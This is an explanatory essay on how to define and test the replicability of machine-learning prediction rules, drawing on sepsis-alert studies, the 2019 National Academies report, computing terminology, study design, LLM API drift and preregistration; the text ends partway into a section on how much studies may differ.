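# Defining and Testing the Replicability of Machine-Learning Prediction Rules

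## What the 2019 report defined, and the terms a prediction study needs

A prediction rule is a fixed mapping from a case's observable features to a prediction of its still unknown outcome. Machine learning produces such rules from data. Hospitals, for example, use them to flag patients who may be about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A prediction rule replicates when several studies, each with its own data, give consistent results for it. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (Parmigiani, 2023) adapted this definition from a 2019 report of the US National Academies, which was written mostly with experiments and measurements in mind.

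### One sepsis model, three checks

In the 2019 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, an international competition for open-source medical algorithms, teams tried to predict sepsis in intensive-care patients at least six hours before onset. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the set-up. The organisers published hourly records of 40,336 patients from two US hospital systems, with 40 variables per patient covering vital signs, laboratory values and demographics. They held back the records of another 24,819 patients, some from the same two systems and the rest from a third, which they did not name and whose data no team saw.

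The team behind a single entry has a training procedure, which is a method that turns data into a prediction rule. The team applies the procedure to the public records, which are its training data, and this produces one rule. The withheld patients are test data, which are cases not used to build the rule. An outsider can now check the entry in three ways.

The easiest check is to rerun the team's code on the public records and see whether it produces the same numbers. The organisers required every team's code, partly for this purpose. A more demanding check is to run the finished rule on new patients from the two familiar hospital systems. The outsider can also test the rule in the third system, where staff keep different electronic records and may order tests on different occasions.

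An entry can pass one of these checks and fail another. Reyna and colleagues found that the algorithms generally did much better in the two hospital systems that had supplied training data than in the third. Algorithms that had learned patterns specific to how one hospital collected its data were especially prone to this. For example, if doctors in one hospital order a blood test mainly when they already suspect sepsis, the fact that the test was ordered helps predict sepsis there, but not in a hospital that orders the test for everybody.

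### Measuring how well a rule does

"Did much better" must be stated as a number, and several measures are available. Recent results for a widely used sepsis model show how these measures differ. The software company Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018 and a rebuilt version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the newer version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold.

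Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the rule flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have sepsis. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, which is what a nurse answering the alert wants to know. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that sensitivity was 60%, then compared the other measures.

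| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The positive predictive value follows from the three measures above it in the table:

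PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Out of 10,000 visits at Michigan, about 410 involve sepsis, and the rule flags 246 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630 false alarms, so roughly 13% of its alerts are correct.

Prevalence alone can greatly change the positive predictive value. If Oregon's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but its prevalence fell to MetroHealth's 1.8%, the positive predictive value would drop from 26% to about 8%, although the rule would be no worse at distinguishing sick patients from well ones.

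The AUC in the last row is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external results for the first version of Epic's model that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

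Computing an AUC does not require a threshold, and a change in prevalence does not by itself alter the result, but a change in the mix of patients does. Half the visits at MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less. If many of those patients had minor complaints, the model had many easy cases to rank low, which may explain part of its AUC of 0.92.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a rule is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk develop sepsis. A rule can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, because halving every predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged but makes previously accurate probabilities too low. The threshold scores in the table show a related problem. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory. A hospital group that used 37 everywhere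 would have missed more than 40% of the cases at Michigan.

Each site in the table fine-tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on. Because a prediction rule is a fixed mapping, Wong and colleagues tested four closely related rules that share a product name, rather than one rule four times.

### Why Congress asked for definitions

Concern about whether scientific results hold up had been growing for years before anyone asked the same question about sepsis alerts. John Ioannidis published the essay "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False" in 2005, *The Economist* ran a cover story on the problem in 2013, and in 2015 a group of psychologists reported that fewer than half of the studies they repeated held up. The US National Science Foundation was already discussing a study of the problem in the social sciences with the National Academies, which advise the American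 government on science. Congress then widened the study to all of science and engineering through the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act of 2017, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation added money.

A committee of 15, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, wrote the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The committee held 12 meetings and heard from funders, editors, journalists and researchers in many fields. Its first assigned task was to define "reproducibility" and "replicability" in a way that would work across disciplines.

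The committee began from four questions that one can put to any scientific result. In slightly shortened form, the National Academies list them as follows:

1. Have the researchers laid out their data and analysis clearly enough for someone to check?
2. On checking, do the data and analysis support the result?
3. Can someone find the result again in the same study context?
4. Can someone find it again in a broader set of contexts?

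The distinction between reproducibility and replicability falls between questions 2 and 3, where new data are introduced. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same input data, code, methods, computational steps and conditions of analysis. Replicability means "obtaining consistent results across studies aimed at answering the same scientific question", with each study collecting its own data. Generalizability is the extent to which results hold in contexts or populations that differ from the original.

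In these terms, rerunning a team's code on the public sepsis records tests reproducibility. Trying the rule on new patients from the same two hospital systems tests replicability, and trying it in the unnamed third system tests generalizability. The committee also allows a study in a new context to count as replication, so the last two terms overlap.

The two main terms come with different expectations. When someone reruns a computation with the same data and code, the National Academies expect in many cases the same numbers, down to the last bit. They allow some variation for complex systems such as deep learning, where the acceptable range is itself a research question. But in a number of systematic efforts to reproduce computational results in various fields, more than half of the attempts failed, mainly because the original researchers had not supplied enough detail about data, code and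 workflow.

A replication, by contrast, may disagree with the original study even when researchers do everything right and report it openly. The disagreement can come from chance, variation in the system being studied, or a difference between the two studies that nobody knew about.

Passing either test does not make a result correct. Code with a bug gives the same wrong answer every time someone runs it. A sepsis rule with an AUC of 0.6 in every hospital performs consistently but poorly.

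A prediction model can be tested on new patients even when other people cannot reproduce the original computation. The National Academies point out that reproduction is impossible when data are proprietary and undisclosed, and Epic's models are proprietary. Wong and colleagues could still test the newer model in four health systems without rebuilding it, because a hospital does not need the training data to check how well the alerts work on its own wards.

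### How to judge whether two results agree

The definition depends mainly on the word "consistent". The National Academies committee did not reduce it to a formula, because fields differ too much, but it set out eight principles, several of which apply directly to prediction.

Anyone judging a replication has to say beforehand which attribute of the result matters. For an experiment, that might be the direction of an effect, its size, or whether it passes some threshold. The choice can determine whether a study counts as replicated. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and found statistically significant results in 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. A year later Patil and colleagues used the same data to check whether each original effect was compatible with its repeat, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and counted 77% as replicated.

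The same thing happened in the sepsis competition. Besides the AUC, the organisers scored each algorithm on clinical utility, with rewards for timely warnings and penalties for late, missed and false ones. The best possible score was 1, and an algorithm that never predicted sepsis got 0. Reyna and colleagues then tested whether the algorithms that ranked high in one hospital system also ranked high in another, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between one of the familiar systems and the unseen one, the ranking by AUC carried over almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.938, but the ranking by utility did not carry over at all, with a correlation of −0.033.

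Once the attribute is fixed, the judgement has to weigh both how close two results are and how uncertain each one is. These two considerations can favour different pairs of results. Michigan's AUC was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.83) and Oregon's was 0.85 (0.85 to 0.86). The gap is only 0.03, but chance is unlikely to explain it. A hypothetical small hospital with an AUC of 0.74 (0.62 to 0.86) would be further from Michigan's figure but quite compatible with it. The National Academies describe the same situation for physical measurements and accept both readings, that one pair is closer in distance and that the other is more likely to come from the same underlying distribution. They add that the spread of the observations should be compared as well as the averages.

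The judgement must also be symmetric, so if result A replicates result B, then B replicates A. A popular shortcut, checking whether one study's estimate falls inside the other's confidence interval, does not meet this requirement. The National Academies give an example from measurements of the fine-structure constant, a basic quantity in physics. The uncertainty range of a 1988 measurement was wide enough to include the mean of a 1997 measurement, but the 1997 range was too narrow to include the 1988 mean. The shortcut therefore gives different answers depending on which range is used. Comparing the difference between the two means with their combined uncertainty gives the same answer in either direction.

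Symmetry holds for prediction rules too, because whether the developer's figure and a later hospital's figure agree does not depend on which is compared with which. The developer has more ways to fool itself, which is a reason to trust the hospital's figure more, but that is a separate question from whether the two figures agree.

The National Academies suggest two thresholds of similarity between results. Results above the higher threshold count as replication, those below the lower one count as non-replication, and those in between are indeterminate. The assessor (whoever chooses the studies that test a rule) might decide in advance that AUCs within 0.03 of each other agree and AUCs more than 0.10 apart do not.

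A small study will often be inconclusive. If a hospital has 20 sepsis cases and the rule catches 12, the sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. At Michigan, with well over a thousand cases, the interval ran from 57% to 62%. Because small, imprecise studies will mostly be classed as "indeterminate", researchers gain little by running them. This addresses an objection the committee considered, that researchers have a reason to run such studies if wide uncertainty makes two results easier to reconcile. The committee's own answer is that nobody should place much confidence in agreement between such uncertain results.

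The last principle is that a replication should not be counted as successful only when both studies reach statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and many fields conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If a first study has a p-value of 0.049 and a second has 0.051, the second has failed to replicate the first by the significance standard, though their results may be nearly identical. A second study with a p-value of 0.03 would have counted as a successful replication, even if its result were further from the original.

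For prediction rules, the standard is more likely to be too lenient. In a large hospital, almost any working rule has an AUC significantly above 0.5. A rule with an AUC of 0.85 in one hospital and 0.60 in another counts as having worked in both, even though it is close to useless in the second. The committee prefers to compare the distributions of the observations, along with averages, spreads and other measures suited to the subject.

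### The same two words, the other way round

Some older papers use the two words in the opposite senses to these definitions. Lorena Barba, who also sat on the National Academies committee, sorted the literature into three groups, A, B1 and B2, in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018). Group A makes no distinction between the words. Group B1 uses "reproduce" for rerunning the original data and code, and "replicate" for reaching the same findings with new data. Group B2 swaps these two meanings.

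The B1 usage goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whose group at Stanford wrote of "reproducible research" in 1992. Claerbout wanted a colleague to be able to rebuild every figure in a paper or thesis with a single command. The group worked on existing seismic recordings, so collecting new ones hardly came up. Language Log's *Replicability vs. reproducibility* notes that much the same is true wherever researchers model large shared datasets, as they do in computational linguistics. Epidemiologists needed a second word because a second study in their field means new people, and in 2006 Roger Peng and colleagues reserved "replication" for such studies.

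Barba traces the reversal to machine learning. In a 2009 workshop paper, Chris Drummond used "replicability" for what others had been calling reproducibility, and gave little justification except that it seemed reasonable. Others adopted this usage, including two microbiologists whose 2010 article spread it to their field.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, adopted the reversed terms in 2016 for the badges it puts on papers whose code and data have passed a check. A paper's results were "replicated" if another team got them with the authors' materials and "reproduced" if the team had built everything itself. The ACM cited the international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, as its source, but Barba found that the vocabulary does not define replicability.

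The ACM has since swapped its two definitions. According to its notice, *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), its publications board voted for the change after the National Information Standards Organization recommended matching the usage in the rest of science. The new definitions apply to badges issued after 14 May 2020. Other computing venues have also adopted them, including ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, which bases its badges on the revised version.

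The ACM's terms still differ from those of the National Academies. The ACM's "Results Replicated" badge requires a different team to obtain the result with materials it developed independently, but does not explicitly require new data. A group that rewrites a sepsis model from scratch and runs it on the original patients' data could arguably claim a replication under the ACM's wording. The National Academies would count this as neither reproducibility, which requires the same code, nor replicability, which requires new data.

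The swap has not made ordinary usage consistent either. In 2023 Parmigiani still described the terms as "plainly reversed in computer science". The ACM's definitions apply only to the badges it awards, and other machine-learning conferences can use the words as they like. The word in a machine-learning paper's title is therefore weak evidence of what kind of study it reports. It is more informative to check whether the second team reused the data, the code, the finished rule, or none of these.

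### What "consistent" leaves open for predictions

Parmigiani recommends the National Academies' report as essential reading but observes that its focus is "primarily on scientific hypotheses". The committee's explanation of "results" supports this. The National Academies write that for studies measuring a physical quantity, the results may be the sets of measurements from different laboratories. For studies of an intervention or a natural event, they may be the type and size of the effects. A rule that issues a separate prediction for every patient, which somebody then acts on, fits neither description very well.

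The committee discussed prediction in a chapter on how various sciences gain confidence in their findings. Nobody can repeat an earthquake or a hurricane, so geoscientists test their models against past events and against new ones as they happen. The National Academies call this validation, which means deciding whether a model matches the process behind the data accurately enough for a particular use. Weather forecasters do this routinely, and the committee reported that a six-day forecast in 2019 was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Validation tests whether a model is good enough, or better than it used to be, but neither the definition nor the eight principles sets a limit on how far a model's accuracy may differ from one place to another before the results stop being consistent.

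The Epic figures show why the choice of attribute matters. At Oregon 26% of the alerts were correct and at Emory 25%, with confidence intervals that touch, so the two sites agree closely by that measure. Their AUCs differ, at 0.85 for Oregon and 0.90 for Emory, with intervals well apart. Under the principles, an assessor should pick the attribute first and then say how to compare the two numbers, but the principles don't specify which attribute to pick. The share of correct alerts matters to a nurse who has to walk to the bedside for every alert, while AUC is more useful to a manager who wants to put the six patients at highest risk in six monitored beds.

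## Stating the prediction claim and choosing studies to test it

Before choosing between the nurse's measure and the manager's, an assessor needs to know what someone is claiming about the rule and which data could show the claim to be wrong. Definition 2.1 in Parmigiani's article addresses both by changing two phrases in the National Academies' wording. It defines replicability as "obtaining consistent results across studies suitable to address the same scientific prediction question", and still requires each study to obtain its own data.

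### What the two edits gain and risk

Replacing "scientific question" with "scientific prediction question" makes the definition narrower and easier to apply. A prediction question specifies an outcome and the information available when the rule makes its prediction. One example is which intensive-care patients will develop sepsis within six hours, given their records so far. An assessor can compare each prediction with what happened to the patient, which requires people to agree on what happened but not on the meaning of a parameter or a hypothesis. When two radiologists read the same scan differently, Parmigiani suggests treating their readings as separate outcomes, because everyone can agree on what each radiologist answered.

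Consistent predictions reveal little about why a rule works. A sepsis rule that depends on when doctors order blood tests will give consistent results in every hospital with the same ordering habits, so an assessor who tests it only in those hospitals won't find this weakness.

Parmigiani's other edit broadens which studies can be used. The National Academies referred to studies "aimed at answering" the question, while Parmigiani's need only be "suitable" for it, whatever their original purpose. Hospitals keep most of their records to treat and bill patients, so the stricter wording might exclude those records. Including them gives the assessor far more data, from more varied places.

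But someone now has to decide which datasets are suitable. Parmigiani calls this a matter of judgment and doubts that an objective definition would be useful. He hopes instead for broad agreement about the data, so that the result convinces many people. This is realistic but open to abuse, because an assessor who dislikes a result can declare the dataset unsuitable afterwards.

### Three claims that need different tests

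A vendor who promises that its sepsis model will reach an AUC of 0.85 in any hospital is making a claim about a fixed rule. To test it, an assessor applies the unchanged rule to data from other hospitals. A consultant who promises that any hospital can get a good model by training one on its own records is making a claim about a training procedure. The assessor has to repeat the training in each hospital and test each resulting rule on patients whose records were not used to train it. A researcher who reports that neural networks predict sepsis better than logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method, is comparing two methods. The assessor has to run both on the same patients and check whether the difference persists across several datasets.

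Evidence for one of these claims can be nearly useless for another. The four hospital systems in Wong and colleagues' study each fine-tuned the Epic model, so their results are at least as much evidence about Epic's procedure as about any single rule. In the comments on Jessica Hullman's blog post *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), one reader imagined a Go-playing program that trains successfully from only one "magic" random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. Another replied that the way to check whether such a program beats top humans is to have it play new matches. The dependence on the seed is a defect in the training method, and a claim about that method is separate from a claim about how well the trained program plays.

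Theoretical computer scientists have a strict definition of replicability for training procedures. In *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024), two independent samples S and S′ come from the same distribution, and a learning algorithm A runs on each of them with the same random string r. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if

Pr[A(S, r) ≠ A(S′, r)] ≤ ρ

The two runs must return exactly the same rule, except with probability at most ρ. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) includes a looser version, which requires only that, for any given case, the two rules almost always give the same prediction. Meeting either version doesn't show that a finished rule will work in another hospital, because both samples come from the same distribution.

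Machine-learning papers often leave it unclear which claim they are making. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) compared how researchers go wrong in psychology and in machine learning. According to them, a typical machine-learning paper reports that a new method beats the previous best on a benchmark, a shared dataset with an agreed way of scoring. They regard this as a contribution to engineering, since others can use the method. But it is hard to refute as a scientific claim, because researchers rarely describe the population behind a benchmark in enough detail for anyone to draw a second sample from it.

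Hullman and colleagues add that a few researchers have tried anyway and found that the original claims no longer held. These findings make "irrefutable" a little too strong, but because the developer never specified the intended population, they could still reply that the new sample came from a different one.

Hullman's blog post helps clarify what a paper claims by distinguishing "we found a model that beats logistic regression on this dataset" from "this type of model beats logistic regression on this type of task". An outsider can settle the narrower claim with the original data and code, but the broader one needs more datasets.

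It also matters whether the claim is about a performance figure or a conclusion drawn from it. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) distinguishes getting the same performance in a replication from being able to make the same research claim. Suppose a new method has an AUC of 0.85 against 0.80 for the old one, and in another hospital the figures are 0.75 and 0.70. The claim that the new method is better has replicated, although its performance has not. The lower AUC would still matter to a hospital that bought the new method expecting 0.85.

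### Validation, and two ways to get studies

Many published tests of prediction rules are called external validation. The assessor tries the rule on data from outside its development and decides whether it predicts well enough for some task. Parmigiani distinguishes this from replicability, which concerns whether the rule's performance varies from study to study.

A rule can pass either test and fail the other. If a hospital group requires an AUC of at least 0.80, a rule that scores 0.82 in one hospital and 0.95 in another is adequate in both, but its performance varies a lot. A rule with an AUC of 0.6 in every hospital is consistent but inadequate. An assessor can often use the same data for both tests, and so should report the figure for each study as well as a verdict. A sixth hospital would learn more from five separate figures than from a statement that the rule was "validated in five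 hospitals".

Parmigiani uses the term "replication by design" for setting up new studies to test a particular rule. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, tested seven algorithms this way, using data it collected in Seattle and Atlanta. The algorithms screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Investigators who plan such a study can choose what stays the same and what changes. The two VA sites shared a computer system and data definitions but had different patients and some different clinical routines. Parmigiani thinks this kind of study can in principle give the most compelling evidence.

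Observational replication uses suitable existing datasets. In tuberculosis, for example, researchers ran three commercial algorithms on chest X-rays from two earlier studies, in Nepal and Cameroon. This approach is cheaper and faster than collecting new data, and the data may come closer to ordinary practice, but the assessor can't add a variable that the original investigators didn't collect.

Prospective studies, which follow new patients after the developer has finished the rule, are rare. Parmigiani cites a database of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which only 4 of 130 had a prospective evaluation. Most assessors will therefore use existing data, which gives them more reason to worry about how they select it.

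### Setting up the test

The assessor should first freeze the rule by fixing everything that affects a prediction, including steps outside the model itself. For example, if the rule replaces a missing blood result with the average from the training hospitals, it must keep using that average in the new hospital, because substituting the local average would change the rule.

If the claim concerns alerts, the threshold is also part of the rule. Wong and colleagues set thresholds site by site, which is a reasonable way to test a score but doesn't test the claim that one alert threshold works everywhere. In the tuberculosis study, the researchers compared whole ROC curves because no generally recommended thresholds existed. A clinic has to use a single threshold, and these curves don't show how well it would transfer. If the developer intends each hospital to set its own threshold, the assessor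 can instead fix the procedure for setting it before testing, and exclude the patients used to set it from the test.

The next step is to try to reproduce the published figure from the original data and code. Hullman argues in the blog post that there is no reason to test a performance claim on new data if it fails on the original data. A commenter who works on language and psychology disagreed. He wrote that he can almost never reproduce published statistics from the authors' data, and that he learns nothing from this about whether the finding will replicate.

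He may be right about general scientific findings. With a fixed rule, the assessor has a more practical reason to reproduce the original result first, which is to check that they have the right rule. If the assessor's copy gives an AUC of 0.78 on the original patients but the paper reported 0.85, a low result in a new hospital might only mean that the copy is wrong.

Reproduction can take a long time. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) describes two journal editors who tried to reproduce 12 papers from a competition to predict children's life outcomes. After 13 months and dozens of emails with the authors, the editors had reproduced 7. When the original records are confidential, the developer can still supply a few artificial cases with the correct outputs. Others can use these to check that a copy of the rule works properly, but not that the published AUC was right.

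The assessor should then write down who has an interest in the result. Parmigiani defines three roles. The modeler builds the rule, the user makes decisions with it, and the assessor chooses the studies and sets the standards for variables and data quality. People can hold more than one role. Parmigiani applies the scheme to four medical examples, including a set of published rules for predicting survival in ovarian cancer and a comparison of sepsis alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

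| Test | Modeler | User | Assessor | Where interests may overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye disease | Five companies, some in direct competition | VA physicians | VA scientists | Assessors work for the organisation that would use the algorithms; some physicians might have ties to the companies |
| Ovarian cancer | 14 research groups | Physicians, once a rule is ready for use | Scientists with US government funding | Some assessors had helped to build at least two of the rules |
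| Tuberculosis | Three companies | A hypothetical clinician in Nepal or Cameroon | Researchers with philanthropic funding | None reported |
| Sepsis alerts | A company that sells hospital software | Hospitals, each with its own needs | Academic researchers | Some assessors worked at one of the 24 hospitals |

Researchers with a conflict of interest can still run the test. The ovarian cancer team, whose own rules were among the 14 being tested, froze all of them in their published versions and released an analysis that anyone could rerun. This prevented the team from quietly improving its own rules. It would not have stopped a less careful team from choosing datasets that favoured those rules, so the inclusion criteria matter too.

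Parmigiani recommends setting criteria before the analysis and using them to collect studies systematically, as researchers do for a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of many studies). The criteria might cover how closely a study's variables and outcomes must match those of the rule, which patients are relevant, and how good the data must be. It also helps to decide at this stage which differences the rule should withstand, such as new laboratory equipment or a different way of admitting patients, and to look for studies that differ in those ways.

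Deciding which studies to exclude after seeing their results can change the conclusion about whether a rule replicates. Suppose a rule has AUCs of 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.71 in five hospitals, a range of 0.13. If an assessor sees these figures and then excludes the last hospital for poor record-keeping, the range falls to 0.04. The record-keeping may have been poor, but readers can't tell whether the assessor would have excluded the hospital if its AUC had been 0.83. A criterion written before the assessor sees the results, such as "no more than 20% of blood results missing", removes this doubt.

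Variables and outcomes also have to mean the same thing in each study. In the ovarian cancer project, laboratories had measured gene activity with different technologies, so the team had to work out which measurements corresponded. Outcomes can be just as hard to make consistent. For the eye study, a second expert regraded some of the images, and a retina specialist settled disagreements without knowing who had given which grade.

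Published descriptions often lack the detail needed for this work. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) cites a 2017 attempt by Johnson, Pollard and Mark to replicate studies that predicted patients' deaths. The papers did not describe their patients in enough detail for someone else to collect comparable data. An assessor who has to guess how a study defined an outcome should report the guess, because it may cause a disagreement between the studies.

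The last step before running the rule is to remove anyone who was in the training data from the test data. Such overlap is a form of leakage, in which information that would be unavailable in real use inflates the measured performance. It is safer to match by patient than by hospital visit, since the same person can return under a new visit number. If a developer keeps its training data secret, an outsider can't check for overlap, and the best substitute is to use cases recorded after the developer finished training. Parmigiani's ban on using the test studies applies only to the modeler. A user may already have learned from them, for instance by choosing an alert threshold after looking at local records, though Parmigiani notes that this changes the nature of the evaluation.

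### When there is one new study and a published figure

Many assessors have only one new dataset. Parmigiani allows a replicability analysis with one dataset if the result can be compared with a benchmark value, usually from the modeler. The benchmark can come from the modeler's validation data, earlier publications, or part of the training data that the modeler set aside. It has to use the same performance measure as the new study. If the modeler published only an AUC and a hospital testing the rule cares about the share of alerts that are correct, they can work out a benchmark together before the test begins.

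The source of the benchmark affects how to interpret performance that falls below it. A benchmark measured on patients set aside from the training data is likely to overstate how well the rule will perform elsewhere, because those patients come from the same hospitals as the rest. The ovarian cancer rules, for example, consistently performed worse in independent data than in the studies that produced them.

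A published benchmark also has sampling error. Suppose a developer reports that a rule caught 70% of 200 sepsis cases, and a new hospital finds that it catches 60% of 100. Treating the 70% as exact gives a 95% interval for the shortfall of about 0.4 to 19.6 percentage points, which seems to rule out chance. Including the uncertainty in both figures widens the interval to about −1.5 to 21.5 points, so chance remains a possible explanation.

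With one study, an assessor can report whether the hospital got roughly what the developer promised, but cannot estimate how much the rule's performance varies among hospitals.

### Freezing a rule that somebody else runs

An assessor who has a copy of the model can keep it unchanged. But many people now make predictions with large language models that run only on a provider's servers. A hospital might send each patient's notes to such a model with a prompt asking whether sepsis is likely. The rule then consists of the prompt, the settings, the method for turning the reply into a prediction, and a model that the hospital doesn't control.

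Providers typically offer version-pinned endpoints, addresses that are supposed to keep serving the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that a provider may still change its software, its hardware or the model itself. The AI company Anthropic tells customers that the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) stay fixed for a given model ID. The systems around the model, including safety classifiers and the logic for choosing each word, can change and occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

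Some changes are large. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. Even a slight change to the model tends to make one word clearly more likely, so a few short requests a day are enough to detect it. Over 23 days they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for one Mistral model were going to a different, larger model. At the other seven, the method shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether it would have affected anyone's predictions.

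Replies can also vary when nothing has changed. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, had a language model rank ten candidate answers, and sent 100 identical requests again the next day. The ranking differed in 22 cases, although all the information the provider returned about the model was the same. Median agreement was 80.5% when requests were repeated within a single day and 80.0% when they were repeated on different days, so the variation came more from noise in individual calls than from any gradual change.

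A full ranking of ten items is a strict test, because one swapped pair counts as a failure. Individual pairs kept their order about 98.6% of the time. A rule that gives a single yes or no should be steadier than the rankings, but it may still trigger an alert for a patient near the threshold on one call and not on the next.

Zhu and Zhang propose that researchers report how firmly they fixed the model, using three levels. At the lowest, researchers give only a model name, and the results apply to that endpoint during the test period. At the second, they use a provider's pinned version, which fixes the weights, but the behaviour can still vary. At the highest, they run a downloaded model on their own machines, with recorded weights, fixed software and hardware, and calculations designed not to depend on how many requests arrive together. Even then, rankings in Zhu and Zhang's trial agreed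 only 98.7% of the time on a quiet server and 89% on a busy one, excluding malformed replies.

An assessor who has to use a provider's server can still check whether the model changes during the test and reduce noise in its answers. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the test program compared the model identifier in every reply with the expected version and stopped if they differed. This check misses changes that leave the identifier the same, so it makes sense to also run a fixed set of cases at the start and end of the test. If the model changes partway through, the results before and after belong to two different rules. To reduce noise, the assessor can define the rule as the combined answer from several calls, with the number of calls fixed in advance. In Zhu and Zhang's simulations, two independent rankings that each combined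 five calls agreed 98% of the time.

Outsiders also have limited time to test the rule, because Anthropic retires old models. The company has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as it exists, but once the endpoint closes, outsiders can't test the rule again unless the company brings the model back.

### Preregistration and the REFORMS checklist

Readers need a dated record to tell whether an assessor fixed the rule, the studies and the measures in advance. Preregistration provides one, because researchers deposit their plan on a public platform before they carry it out. The practice is common in psychology and medicine, and *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts it for prediction models. Researchers fill in the first part of the paper's form before training, stating the question, the outcome,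 the input variables, the data, the performance measures and the methods they will compare against. They fill in the second part before testing, describing the finished model, declaring whether they have already looked at the test data, and listing any changes to the original plan.

They illustrate the need for this with an earlier study of how widely posts spread on social media. Predictions of whether a post would be shared at least 10 times were nearly 100% accurate, mainly because very few posts are shared that often. Predictions of the number of shares from the same data explained only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both and published only the accuracy would have misled readers, even though the figure was correct.

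Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to one choice instead of listing options, and five of the six saw clear value in the procedure. A trial this small, with the researchers there to help, shows that the form is usable, but it can't show that preregistered rules replicate better.

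An assessor testing someone else's finished rule can skip most of the questions about training. The plan should name the version of the rule and its threshold, the inclusion criteria, the definition of the outcome, the measure, and how large a difference will count as disagreement.

A dated plan protects less when the data and the model are already available, because researchers can try many prompts first and preregister the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to run the analysis on the first eligible model released after the plan. They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, language models had to identify AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, when there were presumably none. In about 73% of cases, a prompt or setting that produced a false finding on one model did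 not produce one on the next. In their own preregistered test, 6 of 7 false findings disappeared on the new model.

Deliberately changing the model is a good defence against a result that depends on one model's quirks, but it doesn't test a fixed rule, because the rule changes with the model. It suits the broader claim that a given prompt gives the right answer with any model of a certain standard.

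A reporting checklist helps readers see what researchers did, beyond the plans recorded in a preregistration. REFORMS is a 32-item checklist, agreed by 19 researchers from several fields, for studies that use machine learning to support a scientific claim. The most useful items for replication are those where authors state which population their claim covers, which group their data came from, and why that group represents the population. Many of the benchmark claims that Hullman and colleagues criticise would be falsifiable if they included these details. Other items cover a script that reproduces every result, duplicates between training and test data, evidence from outside the original setting, and the contexts where the authors do not expect their findings to hold.

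Kapoor and colleagues present REFORMS as a supplement to preregistration, not a replacement. An author can try twenty analyses and still fill in every item truthfully. REFORMS excludes research on machine-learning methods and routine commercial prediction, so a hospital that tests a sepsis alert only for its own use falls outside its scope, although most of the items would still help.

Checklists help only if researchers use them. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a newer checklist for studies in which language models summarise medical texts, cites a review of 216 such studies, 98% of which cited no reporting standard. The reviewers judged 89% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of poor documentation of prompts, model versions and evaluation methods.

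## How different the studies may be

Even if a preregistered plan names the hospitals where a rule will be tested, the assessor still has to decide how much a hospital may differ from the original one before the test stops being a replication. The 2019 definitions don't settle this. The National Academies write that "new investigators in a new lab or context" may carry out a replication, using the same methods or different ones. But a different context or population also makes a study a test of generalizability.

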